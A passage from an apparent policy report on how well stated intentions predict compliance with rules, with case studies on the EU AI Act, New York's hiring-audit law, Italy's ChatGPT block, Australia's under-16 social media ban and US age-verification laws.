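The founders' main reasons for moving were access to customers and money. In 11 cases an investor had explicitly asked for the move, and other founders expected investors to ask. Founders also complained about regulation, and many said the AI Act slows experiments and adds to compliance work.

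The Act can't explain most of these moves. EY looked for companies that had relocated between 2010 and 2024, but the Commission didn't propose the Act until 2021, and its first provisions applied in February 2025. Some founders may have left in anticipation, but others probably decided to move before the law existed and complained about it later in an interview.

The study also can't show how likely a start-up is to leave, because EY mostly interviewed companies that had. To find out whether the Act matters, researchers would need to compare them with similar companies that stayed and check whether the leavers were more exposed to it. The bank warns that its sample isn't representative and that no reliable tool tracks relocations. EY found database errors even in the country where a company was founded.

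A forecaster would also need to know how many start-ups would leave without the Act. The bank cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, according to which about 10% of the EU's scale-ups (fast-growing young companies) relocate abroad. Nearly 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. If 12% to 16% of AI start-ups left over the next decade, that might be no more than usual.

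Investment figures have the same weakness. appliedAI reports that in 2021, when the Act was a proposal a few months old, the EU received 6% of the world's investment in AI start-ups, compared with 53% for the United States. A low European share today is therefore poor evidence that the Act drove investors away, unless the share has fallen further than one would have expected without the Act.

Founders' comments about destinations also differed from where they moved. They described the Middle East as an emerging hub with friendlier rules, but only one of the 71 companies had moved to Dubai, and none to Saudi Arabia. Most founders were looking for investors and customers, which the United States and Britain had.

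Moving out of the EU wouldn't free a company from the Act if it still sold to Europeans. The Act covers foreign developers that put systems on the EU market, as appliedAI noted in its questionnaire. A start-up would also have to give up its European customers, and, as under the GDPR, firms with few of them would lose the least by doing so.

### What German firms believe about others

Bitkom's surveys of German firms appear to give only limited support to the start-ups' warnings. The share of firms agreeing that data protection drives AI developers out of the EU rose from 56% in 2023 to 63% in 2025. But the question was about data protection rules, not the AI Act, and most respondents don't develop AI, since Bitkom surveys firms in all sectors.

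A respondent's belief about what others will do can be informative if the respondent has watched them closely. Executives, for example, predicted customers' reactions to the GDPR better than customers did. But most German firms have no similar experience of AI developers, and what they know about relocations probably comes from the news and trade associations. If they are repeating to pollsters what journalists reported about start-ups warning they may leave, their answers add no evidence beyond those warnings.

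In the same survey, 59% of firms called European data protection an advantage for AI development in Germany and Europe. Lobbyists on either side could accurately quote one figure and omit the other, but at least 22% of firms must hold both views, since 63% and 59% add up to 122%. These firms might mean that strict rules attract customers who care about privacy and repel developers who need data.

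### What the large developers said and did

The best-known threat came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In September the company announced an office in Dublin, and it still operates in the EU.

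Altman's statement was conditional, and the condition was never met. He was talking about a draft he considered too strict. OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act put general-purpose models in a separate chapter instead of classing them all as high-risk. OpenAI stayed under a law that differed from the draft Altman had threatened to leave over, so its staying doesn't show that the threat was insincere.

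In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The Commission presents the code as a practical way to show compliance, but the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a firm complies.

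Most of the big Western developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which opposed the code most openly, refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta did not leave Europe, so a forecaster who had treated its opposition as a sign of exit would have been wrong.

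A signature is a stated intention, though a firmer one than a survey answer, because the company makes it publicly and the Commission can hold the company to it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026, and four months is too short to measure whether signatories have followed through.

Companies have withheld individual products from the EU, which is a smaller kind of exit.

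| Product | Company's stated reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | The Irish privacy regulator's request to delay training on Europeans' posts | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a version with fewer features in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms | Apple announced the delay in June 2024 and released the features on European iPhones in spring 2025 |
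| Meta's Llama models that read images | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment | Meta's licence for the September 2024 models excluded companies based in the EU |

These companies did what they had said they would do. They could withhold a product with little loss and reverse the decision within months, whereas leaving the EU would have meant giving up hundreds of millions of potential users. Answers to survey questions about withdrawing or delaying one product may therefore predict behaviour better than answers about leaving.

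The delays provide little evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed competition law and Meta's dispute over its assistant was about privacy. Competition law does seem to have been a real cause of Apple's delay, since European users could get the same features on Mac computers, which that law didn't cover, months before they reached iPhones. But Apple was also in a dispute with the Commission over how to apply the law, so it had a reason to let European customers notice the law's drawbacks.

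### Bluff or bargaining

Critics of the industry can reasonably call the threats a bluff. OpenAI withdrew its threat to leave Europe within two days and then expanded there. The companies that refused to sign the code kept selling in Europe. Start-ups that relocated kept their engineers at home and mostly gave reasons unrelated to AI rules.

The same events also fit successful bargaining, in which the threats helped to soften the law. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A European Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay, citing the missing standards as well as consultations with companies and a panel of small and medium-sized firms.

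The companies got part of what they asked for. The EU postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, but not the rules for general-purpose models. It also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on small firms, and allowed all small and medium-sized firms, rather than only the very smallest, to use a simplified form of quality management. That last change reduces the cost that Commission staff had left out in 2021.

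None of this proves that threats to leave led to the changes. The executives' letter asked for more time, which the companies could have got without anyone mentioning relocation. The amending law attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and late national authorities, which would have been a problem even if every firm had welcomed the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. If she is right, any bargaining achieved little, and most of the original burden will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

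The narrower definition of "safety component" would allow a partial test of how much exit the high-risk duties cause, because it frees some products from those duties while leaving similar products under them. If researchers record now which firms are in each group and what they plan, they could check in 2029 whether the firms still covered withdrew products or moved abroad more often than the firms the amendment released. The comparison would miss any firm that changed its product to qualify for the exemption, and it couldn't show what OpenAI would have done under the draft of May 2023.

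## New York City's law on automated hiring tools: compliance when firms decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some kinds of hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results, so researchers can count how many have done it. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The EU AI Act's similar duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027.

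### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, which it defines as software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement when screening people for a job or promotion. It can cover software that only sorts applications at the first stage, but not software that looks for people who haven't applied.

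An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool before using it and every year after that. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest share to get an "impact ratio". In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the ratio for women is 0.979.

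Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, so their selection rate is 0.789 times that of white men, the most selected group. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from using a tool with a low ratio.

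The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, along with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use it and what the tool assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

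The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe roughly $550,000, plus penalties for missing notices.

### How the definition narrowed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's opinion. Without this definition, the phrase could be read to cover almost any software that a recruiter consults.

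The department's first draft, in September 2022, also covered employers that used the output to "modify" such a conclusion. That wording would probably have covered a recruiter who moved an applicant from fifth place to third after seeing a high score. The department dropped "modify" in December 2022, after the first round of public comments.

Under the weight test, coverage depends entirely on how the employer makes its decisions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the total mark and the CV and interview 30% each, the law covers the tool. If it gives each of them a third, the score no longer outweighs the others and the law doesn't cover the tool, although the software and the applicants are the same. Many recruiters presumably never assign weights, so their employers have to judge how much a score influenced the recruiters' decisions.

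The final rule covered more kinds of software than the drafts did, but fewer ways of using it. The drafts had counted software as AI only if its developers had refined it through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the department removed that condition.

### What people expected

The city made no forecast that anyone could check. For each draft of the rules, the mayor's office certified on a one-page form that the draft minimised compliance costs, but the form estimated neither those costs nor the number of employers affected. The second draft alone drew 175 pages of public comments, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*.

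Some critics of an early draft predicted in 2020 that the bill would achieve little. The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft, expecting it to offer "negligible protection to applicants" (NYCLU, 2020). Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, urged the council in written testimony to "dramatically expand" the definition of a covered tool (Cahn, 2020). He was right to worry about the definition.

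A forecaster could instead have started from what employers said about their own software. In 2022 the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, reported that about one in four organisations used automation or AI in human resources, and that 79% of those used it for recruitment and hiring. If all the employers using it for hiring obeyed the law, about 20% of employers would post an audit.

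### What 155 students found

Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance*, counted the audits about four months after enforcement began. (Lucas Wright is not the Wright who reviewed the menthol studies.) The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. For each employer, a student spent up to 30 minutes searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit report and a notice. The researchers then checked what the students found.

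The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most had hired recent Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no job open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

If 20% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city had posted an audit, the students should have found about 53. They found 14, roughly a quarter of the forecast.

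The comparison probably makes the employers look better than it should, because the researchers had added to their list the 14 employers whose audits they found in a pilot search that summer. A random draw of 391 from 511 would include about 11 of those 14 on average, so most of the 18 audits may have come from employers the researchers already knew had posted one.

The students certainly missed some documents. They didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had overlooked, and two of the 26 that replied supplied an audit. At that rate, the whole sample would have had about 30 unseen audits. That is probably a large overestimate, since an employer with an audit to show had more reason to reply.

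Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed that employer's behaviour, but the change wouldn't appear in a count of audits.

### What a missing audit means

Wright and colleagues describe the other 373 employers as being in "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether they have complied. An employer that posted nothing may have no automated tool, or may have one that it considers outside the law's definition. It may also be in breach because it has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit that it prefers to keep private.

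The problem is easier to see if the forecast is split into steps. Let u be the share of employers that use automated hiring software, s the share of those users that decide the law covers them, and c the share of those that then post an audit. Among N employers, the number of audits is

N × u × s × c

With N = 267 and u = 0.20, the 14 audits imply that s × c is about 0.26. Very different values of s and c could give that product.

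| Users that decide they are covered (s) | Of those, share that post an audit (c) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | Three-quarters of users knowingly break the law |
| 51% | 51% | Half of users think they are exempt, and half of the rest break the law |
| 26% | 100% | Most users think they are exempt, and all the others comply |

A survey that asked employers in 2022 "will you comply?" would have measured c at best. If 90% had said yes and meant it, the forecast would have been 48 audits, more than three times the actual number. The forecast could have been this far off even if every employer that considered itself covered had kept its word. Each employer had to decide whether the law applied to it, as start-ups did when they classified their own products under the EU AI Act, and a promise to comply would lead to an audit only if the employer decided that it was covered.

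Some of the employers that considered themselves exempt were surely right. The 2022 survey asked about automation or AI in general, which includes software that only schedules interviews or advertises jobs. But an employer can wrongly conclude that it is exempt, and nobody outside the company can easily show the mistake.

Employers also had reasons to read the definition narrowly. An audit with a low impact ratio could help someone who sues for discrimination, whereas an employer that posts nothing initially risks only a small fine. The 18 audits the researchers found included 13 distinct reports, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that they weren't covered or kept their audits private.

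A few employers posted audits even though they thought the law didn't cover them. One attached a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, its tool didn't fall under the law. Wright and colleagues list reasons a firm might do more than the law requires, such as caution or reputation, so even the posted audits don't give an exact count of covered employers.

### What the state's auditors found

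In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned, for example, the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and where the companies had posted the results.

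The 17 violations were only potential, and one company can account for several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so all of them had already acted as if the law covered them. The auditors therefore found faults in how companies complied, and their figures don't cover employers that posted nothing, which account for most of the shortfall in Wright and colleagues' count.

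The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also said the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work.

A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who are illegally given no notice usually won't know that a hiring tool was used. Complaints may also fail to reach DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, most never got through to the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

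The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint procedures and closer reviews of audits. But it refused to look for violations by means other than complaints, or to research why it received so few complaints. Without doing either, it will struggle to learn how many of the employers that have disclosed nothing use a tool the law covers.

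Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. The law mentions neither complaints nor inspections. It allows the city to seek penalties and its lawyers to go to court to correct violations. Employers that shared Wright and colleagues' view would have seen little risk in deciding they were exempt.

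### New leadership in 2026

The Comptroller had called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned employers in January to expect more scrutiny. That month Zohran Mamdani became mayor and chose Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. Their first orders concerned hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026).

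In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. By November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their AI tools, including hiring tools. Law firms earn money from such advice, but a company that follows it will at least have to ask whether each tool is covered.

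This doesn't yet show that more employers have posted audits, but it does change the calculation for an employer whose tool is a borderline case. If the city caught one in a hundred employers that hadn't posted an audit, and fined each the maximum for a full year, the average fine across all such employers would be about $5,500. If it caught one in ten, the average would be about $55,000. In both cases an employer could sincerely promise to obey any law that applied to it, but conclude only in the second that this one did.

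### Asking about coverage first

A survey could handle this better by asking employers what software they use, what it produces and how much weight recruiters give the result, so that the forecaster rather than the employer decides which tools the rule covers. Surveys about GDPR readiness had less need of this, because that law covers almost any firm that handles people's data. Employers' answers to the New York survey could still go out of date once the city published its rule, since an employer can get outside the law by lowering a score's weight from 40% to a third, without changing its software. As with the GDPR, the survey would also have to describe enforcement, because employers' reading of the definition probably depends on it.

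Researchers can use the change of leadership to test that last point. Employers must post the date they began using a tool alongside its audit. If researchers repeat the Cornell count in 2027 and find new audits for tools that employers have used since 2022, those employers either ignored the law before or had decided it didn't cover them, unless they have since come under the law by giving the tool more weight. The researchers would need to ask them when the law began to apply. Researchers would learn much less about the effect of enforcement from new audits for tools adopted in 2026, which could reflect the spread of AI in hiring.

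## Blocked services and evasion: Italy's ChatGPT ban and online age limits

People who get round a block on an online service are as hard to count as the New York employers that posted no audit. Asking people beforehand is unreliable because some will hide their plans for fear of punishment, and others, especially teenagers, may boast of plans they won't carry out. Many also don't yet know how easy evasion will be. Ontario's menthol smokers predicted their use of contraband fairly well, perhaps because some already knew where to buy it, but people who have never tried to reach a blocked website can only guess whether they will.

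### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, citing possible breaches of the GDPR. It lifted the block in late April, after the developer, OpenAI, responded to its concerns. The authority had given only a day's notice, so no pollster had asked Italians what they would do. The short notice did help researchers, because nobody had time to change their behaviour in advance.

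Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries. The study of data storage under the GDPR used the same method to compare EU and American firms. Their main measure was whether a user published a release (a finished version of a program) on a given day.

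On the first two business days of the block, the chance that an Italian user published a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the typical 2.4%. Over the next three business days, there was no clear difference between Italy and the other countries.

The 50% fall applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 960 of the Italians did, so the fall amounts to only about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The researchers found no clear change in these users' total activity, or in any measure for users who listed no organisation. Of their eight estimates for the first two days, only the one for releases was statistically significant.

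To find out whether Italians were getting round the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that tracks Italy before the block and so estimates what would have happened without it. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can hide a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase faded over the next three days. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, barely changed, but use of a kind of Tor connection that is harder to block rose by about 10%.

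Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost two days to finding a way round the block and then went back to normal. The timing fits, but programmers could also have recovered by switching to another tool or by going back to working without ChatGPT, which was only four months old. The search data don't show which happened because they measure interest in evasion, and the researchers warn that they may reflect only stated preferences. Neither the search index nor the Tor figures show how many Italians kept using ChatGPT.

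### A larger study of the same block

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The new paper used data on 36,374 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output by code changes and solved problems as well as releases.

In the first two business days of the block, Italian users were about 5% more likely than expected to produce something on a given day. The whole increase came from less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later. They were about 10% more likely to produce something, and their work improved on some measures of quality. Experienced users' overall output didn't change, but over the first four days they were about a fifth less likely to close an "issue", such as a reported bug.

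The fall in releases still appears in an appendix, but it no longer supports the claim that the block halved programmers' output. The newer results suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 was slowing beginners down, perhaps by giving them faulty code or distracting them, while helping experts with routine repairs. However, when the researchers compared people working on the same projects, the increase among beginners was too small to distinguish from zero.

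The second paper also weakens the case that evasion explains the recovery. The first paper attributed a brief drop in output to the time programmers spent getting round the block, but if beginners produced more without ChatGPT, there was no drop for evasion to explain. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the gain shrank after two days partly because people regained access, but they had no daily data on VPN use. They add that many employers forbid such tools on work devices, so people may have evaded the block mostly on their own computers. The study covers only the first week of a block that lasted less than a month, so it can't show whether anyone would have kept evading a permanent one.

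### What Australians expected of an age limit

Australia's age limit for social media is a longer test, and people had a year to consider it before it took effect. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

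Both adults and young people expected children to get round the age limit. IT Brief Australia reported a survey in which two-thirds of parents and almost 80% of high-school teachers predicted this, although 75% of parents supported the limit. Five days before it took effect, *The news story the eyes of the world will be watching* (Ralston, 2025) described teenagers who planned to get round it or move to apps it didn't cover. A 13-year-old boy told university researchers that it was "like trapping water with a net" (QUT, 2025).

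None of this gives the share of children who intended to evade the ban, so nobody can calculate a follow-through rate. The closest figure comes from *Australia’s under-16s social media ban won’t just reduce screen time*, by the market research company Pureprofile. When asked what would change for them, 37% of 8- to 15-year-olds expected to spend more time with friends, playing sport or outdoors. In the regulator's survey three months after the ban began, most children reported little or no change in their offline activities. Many of the 37% were therefore probably too hopeful, although a minority may have gone out more.

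Quilter, writing for UNICEF Australia, interviewed two teenagers who had worried about losing touch with friends, especially friends overseas, and found that this mostly didn't happen.

### Children who never had to evade

Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the ban and again in March and April 2026. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, because children can use some platforms, such as YouTube, without an account.

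The table follows the children who had accounts before the ban. The right-hand column shows each figure divided by 52.4%. The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding and unclear answers.

| Three months into the ban | Share of all children | Share of those who had an account |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account | 37% | 71% |
| Used a restricted platform without an account | 10% | 19% |
| Had used no restricted platform in the past four weeks | 3% | 6% |

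Only about one in 17 account holders had stopped using the platforms. Similarly, in a survey of 1,050 children aged 12 to 15 for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, more than 60% of those who had accounts before the ban could still use at least one (Fortune, 2026).

Not all of these children evaded the ban. When the regulator asked those who still had an account how they had kept it, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said a platform had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older. Some of this last group may have entered a false age to get round the ban, but others may have done so years earlier, in which case the ban didn't change their behaviour.

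Four other answers describe a deliberate step after the ban. Of the 357 children who still had accounts, 8.5% said they had opened a new account after losing one, 7.4% had used a VPN, 10.9% had got round the limit with a parent's help and 12.0% had got round it in some other way. Children could give several answers, so the share who evaded the ban lies between 12% (about 5% of the whole sample), if the answers overlapped as much as possible, and 39% (about 17% of the sample), if no child gave more than one. The teachers and parents were right that most children would still be on social media, but they probably overestimated how many would have to get round the ban.

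Children also used some other services more. The share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share using Pinterest, an image-sharing site that the regulator hadn't listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But children still used social media as often as before. The regulator had no comparison group, so some of the changes may be ordinary shifts in children's tastes.

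### Were the teenagers telling the truth?

In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested whether teenagers were hiding their use. In March and April 2026 they surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, about 45% of them under 16. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% said they had used a restricted platform in the past week.

The researchers then estimated the same share with a randomised-response question. In the original version of this method, a private random draw sometimes reverses the question, so that "yes" can mean either "I did" or "I didn't". Nobody can tell what a particular respondent did, but the researchers know the odds and can work out the share for the group. Suppose the question is reversed 30% of the time and the true share of users is π. The share answering "yes" is then

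0.7π + 0.3(1 − π)

If 56% answer "yes", π is (0.56 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4, or 65%.

The estimate from this method was 64.5%, almost identical to the result of asking directly. It would have been higher if many teenagers had been hiding their use, and probably lower if many had been boasting. Bursztyn and colleagues caution that people often misunderstand the procedure. But Australian teenagers had little reason to hide their use, since the law doesn't punish them and only 22% of the 14- and 15-year-olds thought they could face personal consequences.

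Parents report teenagers' social media use less reliably than teenagers do. The eSafety Commissioner found that, among parents whose children had recently used social media, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% before Australia's ban to 33.3% after it. The regulator's first compliance report relied on 898 parents and carers (Howell, 2026, *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*), so it probably missed some use.

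Even honest answers depend on the question asked. The regulator's figure for VPNs was 7.4% of children who still had accounts, whereas Bursztyn and colleagues got 30%. Their respondents were older, and their survey covered workarounds that teenagers had seen as well as ones they had used. Asking about friends' behaviour can count the same evader many times.

### Leaving and coming back

To estimate compliance, Bursztyn and colleagues compared the 63.8% with the 87.1% of Australians aged 16 to 18 who had used the same platforms. The ratio is 73%, so they concluded that 27% of the younger group were complying. In a further survey, they asked 328 teenagers what share of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. The 14- and 15-year-olds said 68% on average, but thought only 30% were complying.

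The researchers calculated from these answers that compliance would be stable only at around 15%, so they expected it to fall. Compliance can hold steady only when the share of teenagers whose condition is met equals the share already complying. If 27% comply but the conditions of only 20% are met, for example, some of the 27% will stop complying, and the lower compliance may lead others to stop too.

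Compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds had fallen further, to 6%, in a June 2026 follow-up with 792 teenagers described in Max Planck Society's *Social media*. Past-week use had risen to 92%, and half of the teenagers said they had left at least one restricted platform and then returned. A forecaster who had measured the response immediately would have mistaken a brief trial for a lasting change. The revised paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), gives rounder compliance figures of about 25% and about 5%.

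This is one of the better forecasts based on survey answers about a rule. The researchers asked teenagers who had already lived under the ban for months, and asked under what conditions they would comply rather than simply whether they would. It doesn't prove that peer pressure caused the fall, because teenagers would also have drifted back if they had noticed that platforms weren't checking.

The fall in compliance may also be smaller than it looks. With 92% of the younger group using the platforms, a compliance rate of 6% implies a rate of use of about 98% in the comparison group, well above the 87.1% in the spring. If the researchers used the same method both times, use had also risen among older teenagers, whom the ban doesn't cover, so something other than evasion was raising reported use. The regulator's survey, which compared the same children before and after the ban, had found use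 only about 5% lower in the spring. Although it covered younger children and a longer period, it suggests the first estimate of 27% was too high.

A YouGov survey conducted between the two also found high use, with 85% of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 using social media every day five months into the ban (Greenhalgh, *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*).

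### Evading, switching and giving up

Browsing records can distinguish between responses that surveys tend to group together. Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked all visitors from most of those states, while some of its main competitors ignored the laws.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults who use the internet. The panel's operator knows where each device is based, so people who hide their location from a website are still counted in the right state. The researchers compared states before and after Pornhub blocked access there with states that had no block at the time. The first column of the table shows what became of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites. The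 second covers only the sites that restricted access.

| Response | Out of 100 hours at all 25 sites | Share of time at sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that ignored the laws | 50 | not applicable |
| Continued at restricted sites through evasion | 30 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10 | 21% |
| Given up | 10 | 21% |

When a site restricted access, evasion was the most common response, but more viewing continued because websites did not comply than because people evaded restrictions. As in Australia, many people could carry on without doing anything.

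The 30 hours are an estimate, because Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone was using a VPN and counted all the time still spent at restricted sites as evasion. That includes visits to a page announcing the block and visits by people who proved their age legally, though the researchers think both are small. They also couldn't see private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones. The heaviest third of the panel's users averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third only a few seconds, so a small number of determined viewers could account for most of the hours of evasion.

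Evasion lasted at least the two months that the researchers tracked. Time spent on Pornhub fell by a little over half within about a week, then stayed roughly level. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them evaded the block.

Search data are easier to get but harder to interpret. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in states that passed age-verification laws with synthetic controls built from states without them. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that restricted access were 51% lower than expected, while searches for a large competitor that ignored the laws were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

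These figures show the correct direction of each response, but not which response was larger. Browsing records show three times as many hours continuing through evasion as moving elsewhere, although the 48.1% could suggest that most people switched sites. In the same records, time at the two biggest sites that ignored the laws rose by only about 28%. People also search for VPNs mostly when choosing one, so if searches later fall, the evaders may have given up or may already have a VPN.

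The figures that VPN companies publish about themselves are even weaker evidence. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, some companies announced large percentage increases in sign-ups without giving the starting number. If a company normally gets 500 British sign-ups a day, a rise of 1,000% adds 5,000 people, or about one adult in 10,000. Some of them will cancel after a free trial, and others will have switched from a rival company. The companies also gain customers from the publicity.

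### Adults who refused the check

The American records can't show how many adults would agree to prove their age, because Pornhub mostly gave them no chance to. Earlier research had asked people what they thought of age checks, and generally found conditional support and worries about privacy. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, tested what people do by telling 1,635 adults that they would watch clips from films with adult content, but first had to pass an age check. The check was fake, and the researchers never received anyone's documents or photographs.

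| Age check | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box | 99% |
| Estimate based on an email address | 86% |
| Estimate based on a photograph of the face | 51% |
| Photograph of a government identity document | 23–27% |

The last row gives a range because people read different promises about their data. Those told that the service would use their document only to check their age, or would also delete it afterwards, were not significantly more likely to upload it. When the service also asked for proof that a live person was present, only 18% finished.

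Lin and colleagues measured refusal in a setting where participants could only complete the check or leave, and lost very little by leaving. A person locked out of an account full of friends and photographs would presumably try harder to get back in. Adults who tell a pollster they would never upload an identity document are probably describing themselves accurately. But an official who assumed they would all stop visiting such sites would be badly wrong, since viewers gave up only about a fifth of the time they had spent on the American sites that restricted access.

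## Turning stated intentions into a forecast for an AI impact assessment

Officials writing an impact assessment for a new AI rule have no browsing records or inspection reports showing how people respond to it, because it is not yet in force. They often have a survey in which firms say what they would do. These answers can be badly wrong if taken literally, but officials can correct some of the errors and estimate the maximum size of others.

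### What official guidance says

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) is a handbook for officials who write impact assessments. It describes surveys as measuring how people talk about their behaviour, and calls the results "not as reliable as measures of actual behaviour". It rates stated preferences as less reliable than revealed preferences, which analysts infer from what people have done. But it allows stated preferences for new products and new users, who have no past behaviour to study. Firms facing a new AI rule are in much the same position.

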